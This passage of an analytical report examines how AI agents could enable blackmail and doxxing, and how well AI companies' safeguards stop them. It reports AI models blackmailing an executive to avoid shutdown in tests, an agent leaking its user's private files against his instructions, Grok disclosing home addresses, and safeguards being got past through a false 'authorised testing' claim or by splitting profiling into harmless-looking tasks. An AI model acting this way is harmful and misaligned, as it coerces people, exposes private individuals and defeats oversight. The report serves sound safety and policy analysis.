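| Damaging fact | Search public traces or stolen files for secrets | Confirming a secret that few sources record |
| Believable threat | Identify the people the victim would least want to know | Convincing the victim that paying will end the matter |
| Way to reach the victim | Find contact details and write a personal message | Getting the victim to take a stranger seriously |
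| Way to collect | Draft payment instructions | Receiving money without leading the police to the blackmailer |

A promise of silence is hard to believe because the blackmailer can always keep a copy. Let *H* be the amount of money that would be as bad to lose as having the secret exposed. If the chance of exposure is *r* after refusing and *s* after paying, a victim who considers only these things should pay no more than:

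*H* × (*r* − *s*)

If exposure of a secret would cost the victim $20,000 (*H*), and the chance of exposure is 50% after refusing to pay (*r*) and 10% after paying (*s*), the most worth paying is $8,000. If *s* is 40%, that limit falls to $2,000. An agent may raise *H* by finding a more damaging secret, or raise *r* by making the threat easier to carry out, but it does little to lower *s*. Frightened people may well pay more than the limit, and victims who receive repeated demands often realize this too late.

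The price of research matters most to a blackmailer who doesn't care who the victim is. If 5% of dossiers contained a usable secret and 20% of the people with such secrets paid, only one dossier in 100 would earn anything, so the average payment would have to be 100 times the price of a dossier to cover the research. That would be $216,000 at the investigators' estimated price ($2,160), $10,000 at the price of Paleka and colleagues' dossiers ($100), and $300 at the price of an IcebergExplorer profile ($3).

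The two percentages are invented, and a $3 profile would probably contain fewer secrets than a $100 one. But far more private people could pay $300 than $216,000. The calculation also leaves out the risk of prison, which grows with every victim the blackmailer contacts.

### Reaching and deceiving people

*When LLMs Go Online* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested three kinds of attack with models available in July 2024. In the first, agents that could search the web and follow links collected the contact details of computer science professors at ten universities. An agent running on GPT-4o found 570 professors and obtained correct e-mail addresses for 95.9% of them, office addresses for 91.2% and phone numbers for 71.4%. One running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 612 professors and obtained correct e-mail addresses for 94.6%.

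The paper calls the 95.9% "precision", but the scoring was generous. The researchers asked for each professor's details five times and counted a success if any of the five answers matched information online. If the attempts were independent, a 47% success rate on each would be enough to produce that score. The attempts were probably similar, so the rate for a single attempt is likely to be much higher than 47%, though still below 95.9%.

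In the second attack, the agents impersonated professors. Each agent received a professor's name, a university and a claim to promote, then wrote social media posts as that professor. An attacker could publish such a post to damage the professor's reputation, or threaten to publish it. The best agent's posts seemed authentic 93.9% of the time when they recommended AI research, and 73.5% of the time when they made the more doubtful claim that language models are highly secure against misuse. Without web access, the same model's rates were 75.5% and 40.8%.

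Language models made these judgements, and human reviewers agreed with them on more than 90% of a sample of posts. Neither the models nor the reviewers could compare the posts with real ones by the same professors on the same subjects, so the scores show that the posts were plausible but not that they would fool a colleague.

In the third test, models wrote phishing e-mails, which try to trick the recipient into opening a harmful link or giving up a password. Phishing can give a blackmailer access to private accounts, where people keep secrets they wouldn't post publicly. Sixty participants each assessed seven e-mails that the models had written starting with only that participant's e-mail address.

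Web search raised the number of people who said they would click from 6 to 12 with GPT-4o, and from 13 to 16 with Claude. The most successful e-mails appeared to come from someone at another organisation, and 28 of the 60 participants (46.67%) said they would click. The abstract describes this as boosting the click rate "by 46.67%", but 46.67% was the rate itself.

These "clicks" were survey answers, because the researchers never sent the e-mails. People may be more careful when they know they are assessing messages, or less careful when nothing is at stake. The survey also included no genuine e-mails, so it can't show how readily participants would have clicked on a real invitation from a stranger.

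In 2024, Kim and colleagues' simpler search agent collected one person's contact details in about nine seconds for about two cents, so that part of blackmail was already almost free. The more recent agents search for longer and combine sources. One inferred a volunteer's affair from two sets of dates. Finding a damaging fact has therefore become cheaper too.

### Searching stolen files for leverage

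Private files are a richer source of secrets than the public web. Ordinary ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, which works only if they value the files more than the ransom. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) describes how a language model could instead search the victim's e-mails, text messages and pictures for blackmail material, such as signs of an affair or a secret job search.

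Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used a similar approach against organisations. The criminal used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write programs and run commands on a computer, to break into networks and steal data. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal gave Claude Code a file of instructions that falsely described the work as authorised security testing.

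Claude helped decide which data to steal and sorted thousands of personal records, including addresses, financial details and medical information. It then analysed the victims' finances to choose a ransom. The operator threatened to publish the files but did not lock them. Claude wrote ransom notes that quoted each organisation's financial figures and adapted the threats to its industry's regulations. Victims had 48 to 72 hours to pay, and the penalties increased with delay. Anthropic reports demands of $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin in one place, and says in another that some exceeded $500,000.

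Claude also wrote "profit plans" that compared ways to make money from the stolen data. Anthropic's reconstruction of one plan lists four options:

- extorting the organisation
- selling its data
- threatening major donors with disclosure of their donations
- combining these approaches, starting with the organisation

The donor option is close to blackmail of private people with information an agent selected. But it was only part of a plan, and Anthropic does not report that the operator contacted any donors.

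Extorting the organisation first made commercial sense because even the smallest demand, $75,000, equals 250 payments of $300 from individuals, each of whom might ignore the message or call the police. An agent could reduce the labour needed by conducting 250 conversations at once, which makes extorting individuals more attractive than it used to be, but investigators would still have 250 payments to trace.

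### Doxxing for profit and the missing case

People can also profit from personal information by selling it rather than using it for blackmail themselves. Kim and colleagues note that attackers collect profiles from sites such as LinkedIn and Facebook and sell them on hacker forums. The seller doesn't have to contact the people in the profiles or convince them to trust a promise. A buyer may later use the information for fraud or extortion, which makes it hard to trace the harm to the person who collected the data.

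Doxxers can also profit by charging the person to keep the information private or take it down, which is much the same as blackmail. Agents could reduce the work in either business, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many doxxers work for money or how many of those use agents. The AI doxxing tools on Soyjak Party seem more likely to be part of organised harassment than a business.

A search of news coverage found no confirmed case of someone blackmailing a private person with an agent-built dossier. It did find cases like the one in Delhi, where AI made the picture instead of doing the research. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that such blackmail hasn't happened, since extortion is as hard to count as doxxing.

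### Agents that blackmailed without instructions

An agent may also use someone's secret as leverage without being asked. In June 2025, Anthropic published experiments on what it calls agentic misalignment, in which an agent chooses a harmful action to reach its goal or avoid replacement. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in fictional workplaces.

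In the blackmail scenario, each model played "Alex", an AI with access to a company's e-mails and a goal of serving American interests. Alex could learn from the e-mails that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to shut Alex down that afternoon, and that the same executive was having an affair. Although the researchers did not tell the models to threaten anyone, many wrote to the executive and offered to keep the affair secret if the shutdown was cancelled.

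The model's job gave it most of what is hard to obtain for blackmail. The e-mails contained a secret and showed who mattered to the executive, and the model could already send messages. It did not need a way to collect money because the blackmail was meant to make the executive cancel a decision.

Futurism reports that the rates came from 100 samples. The table gives the share of samples in which six of the models chose blackmail.

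| Model | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

In variations of the scenario, either a threat of replacement or a conflict over goals could be enough to produce harmful behaviour, according to VentureBeat. Some models used blackmail even when their replacement would have had the same goals. Adding instructions not to endanger people or use personal affairs as leverage reduced one blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. Claude Sonnet 3.6 once exposed the executive's secret instead of using it for blackmail. It e-mailed the executive's wife, falsely presenting itself as an automated company system, and so gave up its leverage.

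### Was the scenario too contrived?

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute object that the researchers built a story in which blackmail was the obvious next step. The scenario put strong pressure on the model and closed off other ways of reaching its goal. Summerfield and colleagues compare models to actors. An actor's convincing performance as a gangster doesn't reveal a desire to hurt people or predict what the actor will do offstage.

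They also think such experiments need control conditions. A model given two conflicting instructions may sometimes follow the wrong one even in a harmless task, such as recommending a dessert. Researchers would need to compare the menacing story with a harmless one that has an equally strong conflict between instructions before attributing the result to anything like a wish to survive.

Anthropic's researchers accepted much of the factual criticism. They wrote that they had forced models into "binary choices between failure and harm" and that real workplaces usually offer better alternatives, but argued that similar behaviour in models from different companies still pointed to a general risk. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team later said the set-up was dramatic partly because the team wanted results "visceral enough to land with people", including policymakers who had never considered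 the risk (quoted in Willison, 2026).

In one version of the experiment, Claude first considered whether the situation was real. It chose blackmail in 55.1% of the cases it judged real and 6.5% of those it judged to be tests. This is evidence against the acting explanation, because a model playing along with an obvious exercise would probably have chosen blackmail more often when it thought it was being tested. But the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so something else in the model's reasoning may have made it more likely both to judge the situation real and to choose blackmail.

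The objection is persuasive about frequency, since a rate of 96% in a scenario built to leave few alternatives is almost no guide to how often office agents would threaten their users. But a victim would receive the same e-mail whether the agent was pursuing a goal or acting out a story, so the objection is less persuasive about harm. The distinction does matter for the remedy, because a model that is following a familiar plot might behave differently if its training included stories in which AI agents behave well.

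### What newer models do

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) offers some support for this idea. The paper concludes that Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, with very little practice at using tools safely. The model apparently treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and defaulted to behaving like an AI in fiction. In a related test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

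The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar scenarios. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training on examples that also explained the ethical reasons for declining reduced it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, reduced it to roughly 1%. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended values and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

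Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the original evaluation, according to The Next Web (2026). That is a big improvement, but the zeros for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are less informative because both models had trained on scenarios similar to the test. In unfamiliar situations, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that even Opus 4.5's score cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not test.

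A measured blackmail rate of zero also has a margin of error. A model with a true rate of 3% would have about a 5% chance of producing no blackmail in 100 independent runs, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A 3% rate would be alarming in an agent that often faced similar situations, though few real agents should face them often.

Models from other companies also seem to have improved, or at least to recognise this scenario. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail test and a corporate-espionage test on models from several vendors. The models clearly refused the espionage, and in the blackmail test they either refused or ran out of space before finishing what appeared to be a refusal. The paper concludes that a real test now needs harder and less public scenarios, since models may have learned about the published ones during training.

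In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used different simulations to look for new kinds of failure. In one, GPT-5.5 was working on a company founder's laptop and found records suggesting that he was misleading investors. It helped him at first, then sent facts from his files to a lawyer. It later warned the investors as well, although he had told it to stop acting. The agent revealed its user's private information on its own judgement. Many people would sympathise with the warning, but an agent that had misunderstood the records could do serious damage in the same way. Lynch and colleagues caution that their results don't show how common such failures are, because they searched for them deliberately.

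When Anthropic published the blackmail experiments in 2025, its researchers said they had not seen this behaviour in real deployments. Lynch and colleagues now cite the attack on Scott Shambaugh as a real-world warning and say the agent was trying to coerce him into accepting its code. But the attack was not blackmail in the sense used here, because the agent published its accusations without first offering to keep quiet.

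*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) looked for broader evidence in more than 183,000 transcripts of conversations with AI systems that people had shared on X. It identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI appeared to deceive users, disregard their instructions or do something similar. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, while posts discussing such behaviour rose only 1.7-fold. Greater use of agents may explain some of the increase. The method depends on users noticing the behaviour and posting it, so it would probably miss an agent that threatened a stranger while its operator wasn't watching.

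## Who is harmed by doxxing, and how badly?

Nearly all the evidence on harm from doxxing comes from cases in which people did the searching themselves. Researchers have surveyed and interviewed victims, so they know a fair amount about what can happen once hostile people get someone's personal details. Whether doxxing will become more common as dossiers become easier to compile is a separate question, which depends on what holds harassers back now.

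### How common doxxing is

Most large surveys count doxxing together with other abuse. *Who Is At Risk?* (Heung, Weizenegger and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google, asked US adults whether anyone had ever shared their private photos or information without permission. *Online Hate and Harassment* (2024), from ADL, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, defined doxxing similarly, as releasing someone's private information without permission. It counted doxxing as severe harassment, along with physical threats, stalking, sexual harassment, sustained harassment and swatting (a hoax call that sends an emergency service to someone's home). Incogni's *Online Abuse Against American Women is Escalating* (2026) asked women about online harassment of any kind.

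| Survey | Sample | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heung and colleagues | 5,001 US adults, December 2023 to January 2024 | Private photos or information shared without permission, ever | 16.3% |
| ADL | 2,479 US adults, early 2024 | Severe harassment on social media in the past 12 months | 22% |
| Incogni | 10,000 US women, January 2026 | Any online harassment, ever | 27% |

All three figures cover much more than doxxing. Even the first could include cases where a friend posted an unflattering photograph or a former partner shared an intimate one. When pollsters ask US adults whether anyone has ever doxxed them, about 4% say yes, which would be more than 10 million people. But 4% of a typical sample of 1,000 is only 40 people, too few to compare groups reliably.

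The broader harassment surveys are better for comparing groups. In the ADL survey, 31% of disabled people reported severe harassment in the past year, compared with 19% of other adults. The rate among transgender people was 45%, up from 30% a year earlier. Heung and colleagues found that disabled adults were more likely to report every type of attack they asked about, and that people aged 18 to 24 had the highest odds overall. Among the women in Incogni's survey, 55% of those working in journalism or the media had experienced harassment, compared with 34% of those in education.

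Being well known locally may be enough to raise the risk. People who told Heung and colleagues that they had a high profile included a "neighborhood nurse" in a rural community. This group had 1.4 times the odds of having been stalked. If 16% of other people reported stalking, about 21% of this group would.

Harassment seems to be increasing, but the size of the increase is uncertain. The share of women who told Incogni they had ever been harassed rose from 23% to 27% in a year. This would mean that about one in 19 women who had never been harassed before became victims within the year. Incogni acknowledges that women may also have become more willing to talk about it. The company sells a service that removes personal data from websites, so it benefits if people are worried.

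Only about 1% of the women reported deepfakes or AI-assisted impersonation, stalking or monitoring, though victims often can't tell when an attacker has used AI.

### What happens to victims

*When Privacy Becomes a Weapon* (Zhan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 people in mainland China whose personal details someone had published without their consent. Most incidents began with an online argument, for example about a celebrity or a basketball game. The attackers usually posted several details at once, such as a phone number with a real name and a workplace, so strangers knew how to reach the victim and whom else to contact.

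Fear and anxiety were the most common effects. Participants described insomnia, panic attacks and constant watchfulness, and one had suicidal thoughts and needed medication for stress-related heart symptoms. Another described receiving funeral wreaths and knives. Some lost work. When rumours reached one woman's clients, several of her projects stopped and her mentor suggested she take a break. Others paid for new phone numbers, treatment or a move to a new home.

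The harm also spread to relatives. A business rival published the contact details of one man's parents, who ran a business, so they had to answer every call in case it was a customer. A dossier that maps a target's family would let a harasser do the same.

Most participants left social media, at least for a while. Withdrawal is also common after milder abuse. In Incogni's survey, 44% of the women who had experienced harassment deleted or restricted their accounts, 39% censored themselves, and 15% contacted the police. If the people who withdraw are disproportionately journalists or local officials, their withdrawal also harms the public.

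Eighteen interviews can't show how often any of this happens. Twelve of the participants were students, and people who had hardly noticed being doxxed would have had little reason to volunteer. A 2018 survey, *Doxing Victimization and Emotional Problems among Secondary School Students in Hong Kong*, gives a less dramatic picture. About 15% of the students said that someone had disclosed their mobile number without consent, and 31% said the same of personal photos or videos. Having a phone number disclosed had one of the strongest links with emotional problems, but the correlations were only 0.125 to 0.148. Squaring them suggests that this kind of disclosure accounts for about 2% of the variation in emotional problems between students.

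The two studies are compatible. The survey counted any disclosure without consent, and many of those were probably harmless, so a few students could have suffered badly even though the average association was weak. The direction of cause is also unclear, because bullies may pick on students who are already unhappy.

Swatting is one way that doxxing can kill. In 2017, a dispute between two players of an online game led to a hoax call that sent police to an address in Wichita, Kansas, where they shot dead a man who had no connection with the game. The intended target had given out an old address. An outdated address in an agent's dossier could have the same result.

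### Abusive partners and stalkers

Many harassers already know their victims. More than 40% of the women who told Incogni about abuse said someone they knew personally was responsible, although 60% reported abuse by strangers, and some reported both. In the survey by Heung and colleagues, 24% of adults strongly identified with having had a personal relationship with someone who tried to harm them. These adults had higher odds of experiencing every type of attack in the survey, including stalking.

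A former partner may know the victim's birthday, relatives, routines and old passwords, and may have private photographs, so they would already know most of what a dossier contains. But if the victim has moved away, the former partner does not know the new address, and perhaps not the new workplace either. Practical obscurity is valuable to this victim because it keeps the former partner from finding those facts.

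An AI agent could be unusually effective at helping an abuser find a victim, because the abuser can give it detailed information to start from and can recognise a wrong result. A victim who has deleted every account may still appear in a cousin's photographs or on a new employer's staff page.

Stalkers could buy this kind of help long before agents existed. The man who murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer in 1989 got her address through a private investigator, who obtained it from California's motor vehicle records. Ten years later, a man in New Hampshire bought a young woman's workplace address from an online information broker and killed her there. More recently, a participant in Zhan and colleagues' study said a former partner had contacts who could buy anyone's full profile, including details of relatives, for a few thousand yuan (several hundred dollars).

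Heung and colleagues found that 16% of adults had been stalked at some point in their lives, while an official US survey found that about 1.5% had been stalked in a single year. Heung and colleagues describe their figure as notably higher, but because the surveys covered different periods, the comparison doesn't show that stalking has become more common.

### People-search sites and the attacks in Minnesota

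In June 2025, Vance Boelter shot two Minnesota legislators and their spouses at their homes. Melissa Hortman and her husband died, while John Hoffman and his wife survived. Boelter pleaded guilty a year later in a deal that spared him the death penalty (Webster, 2026, *Boelter pleads guilty in Minnesota lawmaker shootings*). He received two life terms plus 40 years (WTOP News, 2026, *Man who killed Minnesota lawmaker Melissa Hortman sentenced to life*).

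Investigators found notebooks in his abandoned car with the names of more than 45 state and federal officials. One notebook also listed 11 people-search services, according to an FBI affidavit described by Lawfare. The affidavit treats the list as part of his preparation for the attacks. Experts told The Record that no earlier case had produced such strong evidence connecting a data broker to the murder of a public official. One of them, who works for a company that sells digital protection to executives, called it "overwhelming".

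The list of websites does not prove that Boelter found the addresses there, because some were also published elsewhere. 404 Media's *The People Search Sites in the Suspected Minnesota Killer's Notebook* reports that Hortman's address was on her own campaign website. The Star Tribune reports that the Minnesota Legislature had published members' home addresses for years and took them down only after the attacks.

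The Boelter case is strong evidence that someone planning political violence may want home addresses, but weaker evidence that restricting people-search sites would have prevented these murders. An agent could have saved him some time compiling addresses, but he was evidently willing to do it himself. Easier searching would matter more to someone with a weaker motive, who might otherwise give up after the first few names.

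### Organised campaigns

Some groups dox large numbers of people for political reasons. *Ticket to Bandera* (Zotova, Lanchès and colleagues, 2025), a report for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in the Netherlands, examines two pro-Russian Telegram channels that expose foreigners fighting for Ukraine. The channels publish addresses, phone numbers and family details alongside insults and calls for violence. The apparent aim is to discourage other foreigners from enlisting and to frighten and discredit those who already have.

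Some of the information reportedly came from hacked Ukrainian servers or from insiders who sold it. Much of the rest came from the fighters, who had posted pictures of themselves in uniform or left location sharing on near the Russian border. Some revealed more when they tried to correct what the channels had written about them. In a war zone, such details may help an enemy aim artillery or drones. Some fighters take doxxing lightly, though their relatives at home may not. One fighter said that people already under threat in a trench would not care about it.

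Zotova and colleagues found that Russian state or state-approved media quote the channels and celebrate their successes. This links the channels to state propaganda but doesn't mean that officials run them. Zotova and colleagues also report that doxxers threaten and blackmail fighters, and that Russia has used blackmail inside Ukraine to force people, including minors, to carry out attacks, citing an attempted bombing of a recruitment centre in Ternopil. They warn that Russia could in future use the same method on EU citizens.

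Islamic State supporters issued at least 19 lists of people to kill, mostly using data from earlier hacks, and at least two foiled plots in the United States drew directly on the lists. The neo-Nazi Atomwaffen Division distributed private information about hundreds of employees of a human rights organisation. A Swiss intelligence firm working for the United Arab Emirates allegedly hired a researcher to collect personal information about supposed affiliates of the Muslim Brotherhood, and that information later appeared in a public smear campaign.

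An agent could do much of that researcher's job. It would help less with obtaining a hacked personnel file, but it could match the names in the file to social media accounts and translate the results for audiences in several countries. These campaigns seem more likely than ordinary quarrels to expand as research gets easier, because the groups behind them already have motives, audiences and long lists of targets.

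### What public comments reveal about AI profiling

Chen and colleagues looked for evidence of harm from AI profiling itself by analysing 2,159 comments on a social media case in which AI search tools had combined public information about students. They used a language model to help sort the comments by emotional response, awareness of risk, reported harm and the protection people wanted. Most of the relevant comments expressed concern, and many commenters felt helpless. They objected to context collapse, in which a stranger uses information meant for another audience.

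The comments help explain that objection, but they can't be used to estimate how many students were harmed. Chen and colleagues chose the case partly because it had attracted so much attention, with more than 13,000 likes. People who didn't care had little reason to comment, and commenters could copy one another's fears. An anonymous comment about doxxing also doesn't prove that the doxxing happened or that AI supplied the information. The volunteers who read their own dossiers in Paleka and colleagues' study were better informed, but they too were judging what could happen.

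### Would cheaper dossiers lead to more harassment?

Someone who doxxes another person must want to do it, be able to find the information, and be willing to go through with it. If *N* people have a quarrel, *m* is the share who want to dox their opponent, *s* is the share of those who can find the details, and *g* is the share of those who then publish them, the number of cases is:

*N* × *m* × *s* × *g*

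Suppose that *N* is 100,000, *m* is 2% and *g* is 10%. If 70% of the people who want to dox can already find the details (*s* = 70%), there will be 140 cases. Agents that made the search easy for everyone would raise this to 200, an increase of 43%. If only 10% can find the details now, the number would rise from 20 to 200. With the other shares fixed, easier searching can multiply the number of cases by at most 1/*s*.

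For names, phone numbers and workplaces, *s* may already be fairly high. Most of the doxxers in Zhan and colleagues' study were ordinary users who searched for usernames, looked through old posts or got screenshots from acquaintances. One was a secondary school student. In *Doxing*, a 2019 study of 2,120 secondary school students in Hong Kong, 12.2% said they had doxxed someone, and few of them probably had an investigator's skills.

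These studies miss failed attempts, however, because Zhan and colleagues interviewed victims and the Hong Kong figure counts only students who succeeded. The findings show that doxxing often takes little skill, but not how many people give up because they lack it. Skill seems to matter more for sensitive information. Participants associated the exposure of home addresses, ID numbers and family details mainly with attackers who had technical ability or access to illegal data sellers. Agents might therefore make doxxing more harmful even if they make it only slightly more common.

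Motive is harder to study because harassers rarely explain themselves honestly. *I'm a Professor, which isn't usually a dangerous job* (2021) asked researchers who had experienced harassment what they thought motivated it. Their accounts suggested that some harassers were protecting themselves, some were acting on an ideology, and some were performing for others. An easier search could help people act on a brief impulse, even though it doesn't create any of these motives. One of Zhan and colleagues' participants began to dox his attacker "in a moment of rage" and soon stopped. If an agent had needed only five minutes, he might have had the information before he calmed down.

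He was one of seven participants who tried to retaliate in this way, none of whom published anything. They cited legal risk, limited practical value, and doubts that it would deter the attacker, rather than a lack of skill. This is some of the best evidence that fear of the consequences restrains people, but it is weak. Even if 35% of such attempts normally ended in publication, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in seven. People who had published something might also not have admitted it in an interview.

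Some participants thought that adults recruited teenagers for doxxing because they expected teenagers to face fewer consequences, which suggests that harassers care about punishment. Agents could weaken this deterrent, especially if they run on open-weight models, because neither an investigator nor an AI company would then know about the search.

Lack of skill, lack of motive and fear probably restrain different harassers to different degrees. Someone angry about a football result can often find a phone number already, and is more likely to stop because they lose interest or fear the police. For a violent former partner whose victim has moved away, the missing address may be the main obstacle. There are far fewer such people, but a successful search by one of them could do the victim much more harm.

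## Do AI companies' safeguards prevent it?

In December 2025, journalists at Futurism used very short requests to give the names of 33 private individuals to the free web version of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok returned a correct, current home address for ten of them, according to Dupré, in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*. It gave outdated home addresses for seven more and correct work addresses for another four. In about a dozen cases, it listed addresses for other people with similar names. It flatly refused only once.

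Grok often added details that the journalists hadn't requested, including phone numbers, e-mail addresses and the addresses of relatives. Twice it gave them two lists of names and addresses to choose between. AI companies often train their models on choices like these. If xAI did so here, anyone who picked the more revealing list helped train Grok to reveal more. In a follow-up test, Dupré found that Grok also gave advice on stalking and suggested hotels where a user might find a celebrity.

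CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online* reports that in early 2026, Grok revealed the legal name and address of an adult film performer who had used a stage name since 2012. She wrote that her legal name became public only after Grok disclosed it, and that other AI scrapers then spread it across the internet. If so, correcting Grok afterwards would have helped her little, because her name was already on other sites.

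xAI did not respond to Futurism's request for comment. An entry in a public monitor of AI harms, the OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025), classes the disclosures of home addresses as an incident, meaning that harm has already happened, rather than as a hazard.

### How other chatbots responded

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, Grok's main competitors, all declined similarly simple requests from the Futurism journalists, so Grok's behaviour was avoidable.

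In January 2026, Sherman informally tested Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI by asking them for "someone's home address". All four refused, but the question didn't name anyone, so even a chatbot without safeguards could not have answered it. The Futurism test is better evidence because it used real names.

Sherman then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else someone might find an address. Gemini named specific people-search sites. ChatGPT described the kinds of places to look and, when asked, listed ten data brokers. Sherman argues that such answers contribute to doxxing, but acknowledges that an ordinary search engine would provide the same information. These answers probably save a stalker a few minutes, whereas Grok did the whole search, including sorting through sites that are often crowded and hard to read.

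In a more recent test, *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), ChatGPT gave a mixture of help and refusal. The test included 17 requests about targeting individuals, such as profiling someone from a name and city, identifying the owner of an anonymous account and monitoring activists. ChatGPT answered one request by explaining in general terms how an investigator would build a profile and infer an address. In another answer, it described a method for sorting people by their politics but declined to write a working program. A refusal like that stops a user who can't program, but the description may be enough for a competent programmer.

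### What the rules cover

xAI's terms of service prohibit using Grok for "violating a person's privacy". Its model card, a document that describes a model and its safeguards, mentions filters that reject certain classes of harmful request. Dupré points out that the card did not list stalking, harassment or requests for personal information among those classes. The terms give xAI grounds to act against a user, but they don't change what Grok answers. That job fell to the filters, which evidently let almost every request through.

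The reasons the other chatbots gave for refusing Sherman imply slightly different rules. Claude objected to sharing private information without the person's consent. ChatGPT objected to locating a private person's precise address, which leaves it unclear how it would treat a politician's home. Gemini objected to sharing any individual's home address or private contact details. Only Claude's reason would clearly allow people to look themselves up. But these differences may not mean much, because a chatbot's explanation of a refusal is not a policy and may change the next time someone asks.

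All three reasons concern types of information that a source states outright. A dossier poses a more unusual danger by combining facts that no such rule would restrict. Chen and colleagues likewise say that existing guardrails often block specific pieces of identifying information and so miss what an agent can work out from many harmless facts.

The researchers also reviewed the policies of ten social media platforms with built-in AI features. Half explicitly use people's posts as material for those features. In some recent cases, AI tools kept showing people's details, including phone numbers, after the original posts were gone. When the researchers reported the problems, some platforms did not reply, and only one indicated that it planned to act.

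### Why intent is hard to judge

A stalker, a journalist and the person being looked up may all type the same request. Sometimes the context reveals a user's intent, for example if he asks for his ex-wife's new address after complaining about a restraining order. But most people who look someone up don't explain why, and a company can't easily check the explanations of those who do. ChatGPT invited Sherman to describe his goal so that it could help appropriately, but it has no way to tell whether the answer to such a question is true.

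Agents make the problem worse because they divide the work into small tasks. IcebergExplorer prompts a model to score search results for relevance, extract passages from a page, update a list of facts and identify gaps in it. Software for recruiters or biographers might send the same prompts.

The matching pipeline from Lermen and colleagues has a similar structure. First, a model summarises the distinctive details in an account's posts, a task that a forum moderator might also request. The search that follows only compares lists of numbers, so there is no request for a model to refuse. The purpose becomes clearer when a model must decide whether two accounts belong to the same person, but websites also check this to find banned users who have returned.

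A human investigator given these tasks one after another would soon understand their purpose, but a model may see each one in a separate conversation, with no memory of the others. The company that runs the model could in principle connect the tasks, but it would have to examine the customer's activity over time rather than decide whether to answer a single request.

### Refusal training

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests by showing them example requests paired with refusals. This works fairly well when someone asks a chatbot directly for a stranger's address.

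This safeguard works much less well against agents. Chen and colleagues recorded how often models declined to profile the 30 researchers in their first test. The table shows the three models with the most comparisons.

| Model | Chat without web search | Chat with search and reasoning | Deep research product | Inside IcebergExplorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 100% | 3% |
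| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | Not tested | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 97% | 0% | 0% | 17% |

The high refusal rates without web search probably reflect a lack of information more than privacy protection. A model with no information about a person can only refuse or make something up. DeepSeek V3 never refused, and every fact it gave was wrong. Once the models could search the web, none of the three refused any request in ordinary chat.

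The deep research product built on Gemini refused to profile any of the 30 people, while the same model inside IcebergExplorer refused only one. Google may have added safeguards to the product that did not apply when other software used the model, or the agent's smaller requests may not have looked like profiling. Either way, someone who tested only the product would have greatly overestimated how well the model resisted this use.

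GPT-4o, by contrast, refused to profile nine of the 30 people inside the agent but none in chat with search, so dividing up the work doesn't always make refusal less likely. The agent still profiled the other 21. In the second test, running on GPT-4.1, it profiled all 30 volunteers without refusing.

These models are now old, but *K2-Horizon* (2026), a newer report on a family of open-weight models, finds the same weakness more generally. The larger models were good at refusing harmful requests in chat, but their safety training carried over only partly to tasks that involved tools. The report attributes this to shallow recognition of risk, meaning that the models responded more to a request's wording than to what it would do. The tests were not specifically about dossiers, but requests for a dossier are worded much like ordinary office work.

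### Standing instructions and classifiers

A company can also give a model a system prompt, a set of instructions that applies to every request. Chen and colleagues wrote one that told models to refuse privacy-related tasks, then tested it with four models at four stages of IcebergExplorer's work.

| Stage | Inputs tested | GPT-4o | The other three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring search results | 586 | 0% blocked | 0% blocked |
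| Extracting text from pages | 427 | 0% blocked | 0% blocked |
| Updating the list of facts | 389 | 0% blocked | 0% blocked |
| Reasoning across the facts | 510 | 6.9% blocked | 0% blocked |

If every model received the same inputs, the instructions blocked about 35 out of 7,648. That count may be too high, because the researchers counted answers in the wrong format as successes for the defence. The instructions had an effect only at the reasoning stage, plausibly because that is where the model sees the collected facts about one person and can most easily recognise the purpose.

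Chen and colleagues tested one set of instructions, and better instructions or a newer model might get better results. But someone who builds an agent on a commercial model normally writes its system prompt, and a person who wants dossiers won't include a rule against them. The company would have to add the rule itself, for all its customers.

A classifier is a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it flags as harmful. A classifier that looked for private home addresses in answers could have stopped much of what Grok did without detecting the user's intent. It would do less against dossiers, because a sentence about two relationships overlapping in spring contains nothing that looks like protected information.

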